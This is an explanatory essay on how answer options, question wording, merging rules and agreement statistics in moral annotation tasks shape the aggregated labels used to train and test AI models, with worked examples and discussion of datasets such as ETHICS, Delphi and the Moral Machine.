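# How response format and question wording in moral annotation tasks shape aggregated labels

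## How a moral annotation task turns answers into a label

Moral annotation is the collection of people's moral judgments about short cases, usually to train a computer model. Researchers recruit annotators, often crowd workers paid by the task through an online platform. They show each annotator a case, such as reading a partner's private messages, and record the annotator's answer, called a verdict. They then merge several annotators' verdicts on each case into a single value, called the aggregated label. The annotation protocol is everything the researchers fix beforehand, from the instructions to the merging rule.

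Developers use such labels to train and test models. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) trained models on labels for 292,000 everyday norms, and *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset for testing them. Labels stay in use for years. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, draws on both collections.

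A stored label such as "wrong" depends partly on the annotation protocol, even though it looks like a plain fact about what people think of the case. Researchers disagree about how much the protocol affects it.

### From the scenario to the answers

A situation in a moral annotation task might read, "Dana's partner leaves a phone unlocked on the table. Dana picks it up and reads the partner's messages." This description leaves out a good deal, such as whether the partner had an affair last year or whether the couple share their passwords. Forbes and colleagues took most of their 104,000 situations from the titles of Reddit posts and advice-column letters, and titles rarely include that sort of detail.

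Forbes and colleagues instructed workers to write the social rules that a situation brought to mind, as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. An instruction like this probably favours plain rules ("It's wrong to read other people's messages") over rules with exceptions.

The annotator then sees a question and a response format, which is the set of available answers. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) pair written actions with images and ask, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" Annotators answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). In other tasks, people compare two options. In *Scruples* (2020), five annotators picked the less ethical of two unrelated actions, and all five judged hushing someone's toddler in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online experiment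 on self-driving car crashes, also had to choose one of two outcomes.

### Merging the answers

The most familiar rule is majority vote, which uses the answer that most annotators gave as the label. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer, for example 70 percent "wrong" and 30 percent "not wrong". *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses soft labels for 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It gives each post a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). Earlier work on such posts typically kept only the majority's answer or the most upvoted comment.

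With graded answers, researchers can store the mean, as Park and colleagues do. A mean of 3 can come from three people who all chose 3, or from three who chose 1, 3 and 5. Park and colleagues therefore also report how far the ratings spread around the mean (a standard deviation of 0.68 points on average).

According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, large projects typically collect about three answers per item. That is very few for a question that divides people. Suppose 60 percent of the annotator pool would call Dana's act wrong. A majority of a random panel of three would answer "wrong" about 65 percent of the time and "not wrong" about 35 percent. The panel would be unanimous, one way or the other, in 28 percent of draws. Some items therefore get unanimous labels even when opinion in the pool is quite divided, whatever the question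 and the answer options.

The answer options can do more than that. Imagine ten people with settled views about Dana. Three condemn the act whatever the reason. Six think it depends on the reason but lean towards "wrong" if they have to choose. One sees nothing wrong with it. Here is what researchers would store under two protocols that differ only in whether "it depends" is on the list:

| | Two options | Three options |
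|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9 | 3 |
| It depends | not offered | 6 |
| Not wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Majority label | wrong | it depends |
| Pairs of people who agree | 36 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The annotators hold the same opinions in both columns. A soft label, which preserves the spread of answers, doesn't fix the problem. It would still read 90 percent "wrong" in one column and 30 percent in the other, because people can only choose from the answers listed. The label also depends on the merging rule. If the researchers discard the "it depends" answers before counting, the label goes back to "wrong" by 3 to 1, based on four people's answers.

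### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of pairs who gave the same answer, is easy to read and easy to over-read, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected statistics subtract that. The simplest form is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can treat the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as smaller than the one between a 1 and a 5.

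The correction for chance depends heavily on which cases are in the dataset. When annotators split nine to one on every case, raw agreement is 80 percent. If the majority always says "wrong", 90 percent of all answers are "wrong", the agreement expected by chance is 82 percent, and kappa is −0.11. If the majority says "wrong" in only half the cases, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.60, even though annotators still split nine to one on every case.

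Published agreement figures vary widely. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), annotators compared lists of values, rights and duties that AI systems had produced for a situation. Pairs of annotators agreed on the better list 57 percent of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.17. *MoralCLIP* (2025) reports alphas for the moral themes people saw in images, ranging from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care. Park and colleagues report 0.74 for their acceptability ratings. I would not rank the three tasks by these numbers, since the questions and the mix of cases differ.

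The *MM-SCALE* protocol also asked annotators to reconfirm any rating that differed by a point or more from an AI model's prediction. The model could not overwrite a rating, but these prompts may have raised agreement by drawing different people towards the same number.

No agreement statistic can expose a push that every annotator receives. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a model of labelling that makes the reason clear:

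$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the answer of annotator $i$ to case $j$ on occasion $t$. The shared reading of the case is $\mu_j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's stable departure from that reading. The other terms are the ambiguity of the case ($\beta_j$), the annotator's general habits, such as strictness ($\rho_i$), and momentary slips ($\sigma_{ijt}$). The function $f$ turns these terms into one of the available answers. The protocol has no term of its own, so its influence must be part of $f$, which is the same for everyone in the dataset. If the options push all ten annotators towards "wrong", their answers look more alike.

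### Four steps of answering

Survey researchers have studied for decades how question wording and response format affect answers, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that those findings should carry over to training data. A labelling task is much like a web survey, with a prompt and a fixed set of answers, although survey respondents mostly report on themselves, while annotators judge something else, often the same kind of item repeatedly. But moral verdicts are opinions, and wording and context influence opinion questions most, because people often form the opinion only when asked.

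Eckman and colleagues borrow from survey research a four-step account of how people answer questions. The annotator understands the question, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the options.

Wording first affects how annotators understand the question. One annotator may take "wrong" to mean inconsiderate, and another may take it to mean a serious breach of trust. The examples in the instructions and the cases that came just before affect what annotators recall, so reading someone's messages may seem trivial after a scenario about a violent partner. Asking for reasons, or for what most people would think, plausibly affects both recall and the judgment itself. The response format most directly affects the last step, turning the judgment into an answer. With a yes/no question, each annotator needs a threshold of disapproval above which the answer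 becomes "wrong", and two people who disapprove equally can set different thresholds.

People also tend to stay within the options they see. *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (Martin, 2006) describes an experiment that asked about the most important problem facing the United States, just as a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five respondents named food and energy shortages when they could answer freely. When they chose from a list without that answer, only one respondent volunteered it.

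The steps can happen out of order. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the options can lead a respondent to reinterpret the question or recall something new. An annotator who sees "it depends" may only then wonder why Dana picked up the phone. The format has then changed the annotator's judgment as well as how they report it. Some annotators instead satisfice, settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

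An extra option doesn't always matter, though. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which half the labellers had a "don't know" button. Fewer than three percent chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not shift. The result only partly applies to Dana's case, because "it depends" is an answer, unlike "don't know". Martin also cautions that little research shows that people actually go through the four steps. The account is therefore most useful as a list of places to look for an effect.

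### The split-ballot experiment

To test whether a format changes the answers, researchers run a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of the same question and compare the results. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the version, plus some random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. Martin calls such experiments ultimately the only way to evaluate the effects of wording.

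A split ballot gives each version to different people because a person's first answer influences their second. Martin gives the example of Americans who were much more willing to admit communist reporters to their country if they had just answered a question about American reporters in a communist country. A split ballot shows how much the share choosing each answer changes between versions, but not which individuals would have answered differently.

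In the classic example from 1941, which Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*, Donald Rugg asked half a sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent would forbid them. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) ran two experiments on other topics and found that both verbs measure the same attitude, but people express it differently on the answer options. This places the effect at the fourth step. Frankovic notes that gaps as large as Rugg's are the exception. In a 1989 test about a speech by an admitted communist, 34 percent would forbid it and 35 percent would not allow it.

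In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen designs for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. All the annotators saw the same definitions and decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Only the layout and order of the two questions varied. The share of "hate speech" answers ranged from 26.8 percent, when both questions were on one screen, to 33.5 percent, when annotators went through all their tweets for hate speech first. The share of "offensive language" answers ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 percent.

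Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from the five designs. Alpha between designs was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures overstate the effect of the design because each label came from three people. Two random panels of three from the 60–40 population above would reach the same majority only 54 percent of the time, even with identical screens. The shifts in the overall shares are firmer evidence because they are based on about 9,000 answers per design. These shifts are moderate and come from changes that few dataset builders would think worth reporting.

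### Manufactured consensus

Manufactured consensus is agreement in the labels that disappears under another, equally defensible protocol. The other protocol must be equally defensible because a confusing question can also break up agreement, and that would prove nothing about the original labels. Both protocols are defensible in Dana's case because two options force people to commit themselves, while three options let them report a view that many of them hold.

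A fall in raw agreement is not enough by itself, because more options give people more ways to differ. Ten people who all strongly disapprove will still choose different points near the top of a nine-point scale. The comparison has to concern what users take the label to mean. The nine-to-one result is accurate if "wrong" means only that people lean towards disapproval, but if a developer reads it as "wrong whatever the reason", only three people agree.

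## Four views of what agreement in moral labels shows

Suppose nine in ten annotators say it is wrong for Dana to read the messages on a partner's phone. Some researchers would attribute that agreement to the answer options, and others to a moral view that people share. A third group would ask which of several moral judgments the question called for, and a fourth would ask whether the annotators had any verdict before they read the question. Few people hold the same view about every case, and some of the works below support more than one.

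### The format makes the agreement

Respondents can't express an opinion that the answer options leave out. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raise this problem with the Moral Machine, an experiment in which visitors had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill. The experiment's makers concluded that people want cars to favour some groups, such as the young over the old. Bigman and Gray object that every option treats the groups unequally, so a visitor who wants the car to ignore age can't say so directly. When Bigman and Gray added a "treat equally" option, it was the most common answer to all but one of their questions.

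Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between killing black and white pedestrians. The aggregated answers might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same caution applies to gender, age and social status.

The argument works only if many annotators already hold a view that is missing from the list, and choose the added option because it expresses that view, not because it sounds nicer or takes less effort. The ten imaginary annotators who judged Dana met both conditions by design, but real annotators may not. When both conditions are met, collecting more answers in the same format only makes the label look more certain.

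Critics of Delphi, an AI model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions, raise similar doubts about the cases and the questions. Delphi's makers trained it on crowd workers' judgments from several earlier datasets, including Social Chemistry and ETHICS. Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that such labels are no basis for a machine's moral verdicts. Their revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), extends the criticism to similar models.

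Talat and colleagues object that the data mix several kinds of judgment. Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon. These cases concern health and religious rules, and it isn't obvious that they are moral matters. The word "should" is also ambiguous. The answer to "should I do my homework?" may depend on what I want, on my goals or on the rules, and Talat and colleagues count only the question about rules as ethical. Two annotators can therefore give the same answer without making the same moral judgment.

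The cases also lack context. A snippet such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing and from whom, and it may be impossible to know in advance which details matter. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text. They also doubt that the annotators' moral views were diverse. Where the source datasets report demographics, the annotators are overwhelmingly white and American, and they find no sign that anyone asked the workers about their moral attitudes. They argue that, at best, a model trained on such data reproduces the answers that population would have given at that time.

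Another objection is that the verdicts should not be merged at all. Averaging a crowd's guesses about an ox's weight works because the ox has an actual weight to check the average against. Moral questions have no such check, so Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat the average verdict as the correct one. In parts of Europe a majority holds anti-Roma views, and a model trained on majority opinion could learn them. Disagreement and debate have led societies to abandon other widely held views, such as 19th-century justifications of slavery. A model that only issues the merged verdict gives people no way to contest it.

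Delphi's makers present the model as a description of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that issues moral verdicts also gives people guidance about what they ought to do, which creates a problem for its makers. Conflicting verdicts are expected in a description of people's views, but they are useless as guidance because nobody can follow all of them. The diversity that Delphi's makers count as a strength would then make an ideal model contradict itself.

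Only the objections about mixed judgments and missing context cast doubt on whether annotators agree. The ox argument concerns whether agreement makes a verdict right, so it would hold even if annotators gave the same verdict under every protocol.

### The agreement is real

Most people would condemn stealing from a friend whether the question said "wrong", "inappropriate" or "forbidden". *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) tested whether wording matters in harder cases, because psychologists who use different moral words need to know whether they can compare their results. Changing the word moved some average ratings slightly, but not across the midpoint of the scale. For example, people called incest more wrong than blameworthy, but they didn't call it blameless. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that wording affected the strength of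 verdicts but not their direction.

They also argue that this result is to be expected, because the mental mechanisms that produce moral judgments are unlikely to vary much with fine differences in English vocabulary. A verdict that stays the same when the word changes therefore probably comes from the person and not from the question. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, such as killing one person to save several, so the result is more impressive than it would be for a clear case like theft.

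Hendrycks and colleagues, who made ETHICS, rely on many cases that hardly anyone disputes. They note that taking a penny from the street is usually fine, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. A model that can't tell the two apart lacks something basic, and harder dilemmas would be a poor place to start.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the complaint about context by assuming that each scenario's text contains everything essential. Their ETHICS dataset therefore labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. "Wrong" here means "wrong unless something unusual is going on", and people can agree on that without agreeing about every exception. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, dropped scenarios on which annotators disagreed, and kept a separate set of contentious cases to test whether models can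 detect disagreement. On this view, an agreement filter finds cases that already have a consensus rather than creating one. Because the scenarios were selected for agreement, the dataset can't show how common such cases are in everyday life.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who built Delphi, defend the wider use of crowd verdicts in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments of many cases and then look for shared patterns. Researchers make fewer moral choices of their own, though still some, when they start from many people's views on simple, familiar situations than when they have to choose abstract principles to start from.

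Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd can share a prejudice, and they want to use principles of justice to correct what a model learns from the crowd. They also say that publishing the judgments doesn't mean endorsing them. They therefore disagree with Talat and colleagues about how the crowd's agreement may be used more than about whether it exists.

The evidence about wording has two limits. The average rating can stay on one side of the midpoint while individual ratings cross it in both directions. Everyone in the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues also answered on the same nine-point scale, so it tested the effect of the moral word but not of the answer options. It is quite possible that O'Hara and colleagues are right about wording and that Bigman and Gray are right about answer options.

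### Different questions measure different judgments

Suppose Dana mistakes a partner's phone for her own and reads two messages before noticing. One annotator says Dana did nothing morally wrong, and another says she deserves a little blame for not looking properly. The annotators may agree about everything that happened and everything that matters morally, even though their labels differ.

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews the psychology and separates four classes of judgment that researchers often treat as one:

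| Judgment | What it is usually about | What people take into account | A question about Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anything | Behaviour and outcome | How bad was this? |
| Norm judgment | An intentional act, usually still to come | The act | Is Dana allowed to read the messages? |
| Wrongness | An intentional act already done | The act and the person's mental states | Was it morally wrong to read them? |
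| Blame | An intentional act, or an unintended one and its outcome | Outcome, cause, intention, reasons, and whether the person could have prevented it | How much blame does Dana deserve? |

Malle says some of this scheme rests on evidence and some is more speculative. Its main idea is that people use these judgments for different purposes. They state norms to teach or warn others, and they call an act wrong to mark a violation. They blame people to change future behaviour, so blame has to cover careless accidents as well as deliberate acts.

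The best-known evidence is *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), which found that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what the person believed and wanted, while judgments of blame also depend on whether the person caused harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) extends the contrast to punishment, praise and judgments of character. If two people drive home drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, an annotator could, without contradiction, call both acts equally wrong and assign more blame to the driver who hit the pedestrian.

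Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that annotators label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked a normative one. For example, a person who answers yes to "Did Dana read the messages without permission?" may hesitate over the seemingly equivalent "Did Dana break a rule against reading messages without permission?" if Dana had an excuse.

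One difficulty for this view is that some studies, including the one by O'Hara and colleagues, found very similar ratings for different moral words. Malle replies that those studies may have hidden the differences. Participants judged acts that someone had already performed, which could have led them to read a question about permissibility as one about wrongness. They also had to give ratings, although people mostly treat an act as either permissible or not. He argues that when a question or its options don't fit the case, people reinterpret the question or pick the least objectionable answer.

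This view is plausible, but it could explain away almost any null result. It is testable only if its holders say beforehand in which cases the judgments should differ. Malle partly does this by asking for experiments that vary the timing of the act and the response format. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since O'Hara and colleagues themselves warn against treating wrongness and blame as interchangeable.

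Jiang and colleagues see no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions, and they included judgments of both in Delphi's training data. One can accept this view and still distinguish wrongness from blame, because rude acts can be accidental too.

If the judgments are separate, the same case can have different labels in two datasets without either label being mistaken. A consensus can also be genuine but limited to one judgment. Annotators who agree that Dana acted wrongly may still differ in how much they blame Dana.

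### Many verdicts are formed in answering

The arguments so far mostly rest on the assumption that annotators have a judgment, which a protocol records well or badly. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who helped to run the Moral Machine, raise the possibility that people's preferences aren't settled. In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, they discuss why the Moral Machine's results differed from those of a survey with an equality option. The two methods may measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or each may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". They don't say which explanation they believe.

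Preferences of the second sort are often called constructed, because people form them when they need an answer. The idea fits judgments about self-driving cars well, since few people had ever considered which pedestrian a car should hit. It could also apply to many short scenarios, where annotators have to fill in missing details. Malle notes, for instance, that participants infer thoughts and motives that are not in the story.

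Order effects offer some support for this view. In the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues, people's ratings of the runaway-train cases depended on which version they read first. That is hard to explain if everyone had already decided what they thought of each case.

If people form a verdict only when they are asked, the protocol has no earlier verdict to distort. They reach one conclusion about Dana when given two options and another when given three, and neither is an opinion they already held. Consensus can still be manufactured, because the test for it compares two defensible protocols and doesn't require knowing what people thought beforehand.

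This view is most credible for unfamiliar or finely balanced cases. It is less credible for cases such as torturing children, which people already oppose before they see a questionnaire. How many unfamiliar or finely balanced cases a dataset contains is an empirical question.

### Where the views part

The views lead to different expectations on six points:

| | The format makes it | The agreement is real | Several judgments | Formed in answering |
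|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new protocol change direction or only strength? | Direction, when the old options left out a common view | Mostly strength | Direction, but only in cases that separate the judgments, such as accidents | Direction, mainly in unfamiliar cases |
| Is there one judgment or several? | Usually one, poorly recorded | One overall verdict, which different words express more or less strongly | Several, each sensitive to different facts | It depends on what people are asked |
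| What does an opt-out mean? | A real verdict that many people hold | Doubt about a hard case, rare in clear ones | Often, that the question doesn't fit the case | A convenient answer, sensitive to its phrasing |
| What do reasons do? | Bring out conditions that the options left out | Explain a verdict without changing it | Differ with the question | Help to create the verdict |
| What do agreement filters hide? | Cases that needed another option | Careless answers and a minority of contentious cases | Cases in which annotators answered different questions | Cases on which people have no settled view |
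| Does a judgment exist apart from the question? | Yes, and better options reveal it | Yes, and most formats reveal it | Yes, but each judgment needs its own question | Not always |

A change in the strength of moral ratings can also change their direction. Suppose that ratings on a nine-point scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, that everyone above 5 would answer "wrong" to a yes/no question, and that a new word lowers every rating by 0.3. If the average starts at 7.5, the share answering "wrong" falls from 89 to 86 percent. If it starts at 5.2, the share falls from 54 to 48 percent and the majority label flips. Because a small shift like this reverses the label only in close cases, the claim that wording rarely changes direction depends on how many close cases the dataset contains.

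Researchers can test whether people make several moral judgments or just one by varying the facts of a case as well as the question. If adding harm raises ratings of blame but not of wrongness, the two words measure different things. If both ratings rise, the evidence favors the simpler account, that people form one overall verdict.

People may choose an opt-out option out of conviction or because it is the easiest answer, so its popularity alone is weak evidence of what they believe. Rewording the option helps distinguish these reasons. Awad and colleagues point out that "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" could just as accurately read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Someone who firmly believes in equal treatment should accept both versions, while someone drawn to the pleasant wording may not.

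The reasons people give for a moral verdict can be evidence about that verdict, but giving reasons can also change it. Malle describes data in which people explained permissibility mostly by good or bad consequences, and wrongness more by norms and the person's mental states. This fits the view that asking whether an act is permissible calls for a different judgment than asking whether it is wrong. The data don't show whether giving a reason changes the verdict, because that would require a comparison with people who gave none.

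Filtering out cases on which annotators disagree doesn't show why they disagreed. They may have lacked a suitable option, read "wrong" in different ways, or had no settled opinion. Researchers would have to give the dropped cases to new annotators under another protocol to find out which. A filter can also keep cases that divide annotators in general, because a panel of three is sometimes unanimous by chance.

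The hardest point to test is whether a judgment exists apart from the question, because researchers have to ask a question to find out. They can ask the same people again some weeks later, ideally in another format. Stable answers would suggest a settled judgment, although people might just remember what they said. If the answers change, people may have formed their verdict on the spot, answered carelessly or changed their minds.

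## Yes/no answers and graded scales

Two people can both call an act "wrong" even if one finds it slightly rude and the other would end a relationship over it. A yes/no question records only that both disapprove enough to say so. A graded scale, such as 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable), also records how much they disapprove, but annotators have to decide what the numbers mean.

### The threshold model

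A simple model connects the two formats. Each annotator has a degree of disapproval, $s$, and answers "wrong" when $s$ is above a threshold, $t$. The share of annotators who answer "wrong" is then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(s > t)$$

Suppose ten annotators rate two cases from 1 to 9, and anyone who rates a case above 5 would answer "wrong" to a yes/no question about it. In one case, Dana reads a notification that lights up on her partner's phone. In the other, she searches the phone because she suspects an affair.

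| | Reads a notification | Searches the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | ten 6s | six 9s and four 2s |
| Share answering "wrong" | 100% | 60% |
| Majority label | wrong | wrong |
| Mean rating | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.4 |

The yes/no answers don't show how mild the disapproval of the first act is, since all ten people would also have answered "wrong" if they had rated it a 9. For the second act, averaging the ratings hides the division. The mean of 6.2 suggests mild disapproval of searching the phone, a view that none of the ten holds. Graded answers can therefore produce a false consensus too, if researchers keep only the mean. A soft label shows the 60–40 split over the second act but not how mild the disapproval of the first is, so researchers need to keep all the ratings to see both.

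The yes/no format can also create disagreement. If five of the ten people have a threshold of 5 and the other five have a threshold of 7, they split evenly over the notification, even though they all disapprove of it to exactly the same degree. More generally, if disapproval and thresholds both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the share answering "wrong" is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_s - \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2}}\right)$$

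Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the average disapproval and the average threshold, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are their standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yes/no answers alone can't separate these four quantities. If everyone's threshold is 5, an average disapproval of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 84 percent "wrong" answers, and so does an average of 7 with a standard deviation of 2.

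A soft label therefore doesn't measure severity. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compares language models' scores with human labels, including labels for a large collection of online comments. Each comment's label is the share of annotators who marked it as toxic. The models' toxicity scores matched these labels less well than their sentiment scores matched human sentiment ratings. The paper suggests this may be because the share doesn't measure how toxic a comment is.

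### What the numbers on a scale mean

The middle of a scale is especially ambiguous. An annotator who gives Dana's search a 5 may consider it morally neutral, be unsure because the case leaves out too much, or feel torn between the breach of privacy and the partner's possible deceit. This ambiguity makes it harder to interpret the finding that moral words seldom move an average across the midpoint.

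Some researchers use scales without a midpoint. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* used a six-point scale to capture more nuance than yes/no answers would, with an even number of points so that participants had to take a clear stance. But removing the midpoint can change the question participants are answering. *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment* (2017) reports experiments on whether people see a morally relevant difference between two options. People expressed qualitatively different judgments depending on whether the scale had an odd or even number of points.

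The paper's explanation is that the scale itself conveys an assumption. Presumably, a scale with a midpoint lets people answer that there is no moral difference, while a scale without one implies that there must be a difference to find. The paper tests and rejects several explanations based on simple measurement error. If the paper is right, the scale affects how people understand the question as well as how they report a judgment they have already made.

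The wording attached to each number also affects what a rating means. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* used a seven-point scale on which 1 meant "forbidden", 4 meant "permissible" and 7 meant "obligatory". A 4 on that scale is a clear yes to whether the act is permissible, so it would be a mistake to treat it as neutral.

Researchers who convert graded ratings into two classes have to decide where the middle ratings go, and that choice can change the results a lot. MM-SCALE uses a five-point scale, and for one of their tests of AI models, Park and colleagues count a mean rating below 2.5 as low acceptability. About 22 percent of the 21,977 scenarios meet that criterion. Another 20 percent have a mean that rounds to 3, and counting those as not acceptable would raise the share to 42 percent using the same ratings.

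People also rate a case relative to whatever they are comparing it with. The same dog can be big for a pet and small for a mammal. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments on this effect in moral ratings. Participants rated a humiliating prank as immoral as, or more immoral than, an internationally recognised war crime involving murder. They were probably judging the prank against other pranks and the war crime against other war crimes, rather than expressing a belief that the prank was at least as bad.

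These results disappeared when the researchers used magnitude estimation, in which people judge each act against an explicit benchmark. The researchers also applied this method to a recent study of moral luck (the question of whether bad results outside a person's control make their conduct worse) and reached essentially the opposite conclusion. In a dataset, annotators who spend an hour on petty quarrels might give a 9 to an act they would have rated 4 among violent crimes. Yes/no answers may have the same problem, since the threshold for "wrong" could also shift.

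The order of cases can also affect graded answers. *Reluctance to Downplay* (seven experiments, 6,075 US adults) found that people readily condemn a worse act more strongly when they judge it after a milder one, but often condemn both equally when they judge the worse act first. A yes/no question would usually miss this effect because people would call both acts wrong in either order. In the MM-SCALE protocol, annotators rate several actions for the same image in sequence, so the differences between their ratings could depend partly on which action came first.

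Annotators also use the scale differently. Some give 1s and 9s freely, while others stay between 3 and 7. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread. But a person with a high average may hold stricter moral views, in which case the correction would remove a real moral difference along with the difference in scale use.

Finally, the steps on the scale may be unequal. A mean treats the distance from 5 to 6 as equal to the distance from 8 to 9, although the first can separate "not wrong" from "wrong" and the second only separates two strong condemnations. Suppose the real distance between a 6 and a 9 is 1.5 points instead of 3, so that a 9 should count as 7.5. The mean for Dana's search then drops from 6.2 to 5.3, and the search now looks less wrong than reading the notification, which has a mean of 6.0. The yes/no labels don't change,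 because rescaling doesn't move any annotator's answer across the threshold.

### Comparing agreement across formats

Raw agreement almost always looks better with fewer options. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) gives an example from outside morality. Annotators rated on a five-point scale whether political statements relied on evidence and on intuition. On average, 49 percent of annotators chose the most common rating for evidence, and 51 percent chose the most common rating for intuition. When the researchers merged the five points into two classes, with "neutral" counted as disagreement, both figures rose to about 72 percent.

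Most of the texts had five annotators. If five people picked at random, with every option equally likely, the most common answer would get 46 percent of the votes on average with five options and 69 percent with two. Reducing the number of options could therefore produce nearly the whole improvement by chance alone. The study also reports low agreement between individual annotators after correcting for chance.

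Agreement under the two formats can be compared more fairly when both are put into the same units. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five judged the look of images, either by rating them on five levels or by comparing two at a time, with ties allowed. At least four of the five gave the same rating to only 23.1 percent of images. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, at least four agreed on 52.7 percent of pairs, against 65.6 percent when people compared the images directly. Direct comparison still produced more agreement, but the gap was much smaller than it was with the unconverted ratings.

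Comparison doesn't always work best, however. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) studied labels for language hostile to autistic people and found that a two-way scale consistently gave the highest agreement, while comparing sentences gave the lowest and took twice as long. Annotators working alone seemed to prefer finer distinctions, and half of them labelled certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic". When they labelled as a group, they called the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic and the middle category disappeared.

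Krippendorff's alpha can treat the same answers as categories or as points on an ordered scale:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two annotators' answers to the same case, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two answers in the dataset. For categories, every disagreement has a distance of 1, while for ordered answers the distance grows with the gap between them on the scale.

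Suppose one annotator rates four cases 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another rates them 3, 5, 7 and 9. They never give the same number, so alpha is 0 if the numbers are treated as categories. If disagreements are weighted by squared distance, alpha is 0.92. If researchers split the scale into ratings up to 5 and ratings above 5, the two annotators agree on every case. All three results are correct, but the first measures whether the ratings match exactly, the second how close they are, and the third whether they fall on the same side of the cutoff.

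Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, report both kinds of alpha for three annotators who labelled 229 acts. The categorical alpha was 0.895 for the moral theme of each act, such as care or loyalty, and the ordinal alpha was 0.948 for how good or bad the act was, on a five-level scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. The two figures use different distances, so the higher ordinal alpha doesn't show that people agree more about degree than about theme. The acts also ranged from self-sacrifice to grave crimes, which makes $D_e$ large, so small differences between annotators hardly lower the ordinal alpha.

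Annotators can agree on which of two actions is better but agree far less on how much better it is. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) showed five annotators 242 pairs of phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Alpha was 0.977 for which version was better, but only 0.335 for how much worse the other was on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers had written each pair to have a better version, and many pairs concerned manners, prudence or taste, so the first figure is weak evidence of agreement on hard moral cases. The gap still fits the threshold model, because people can be on the same side of a threshold without agreeing on how far they are from it.

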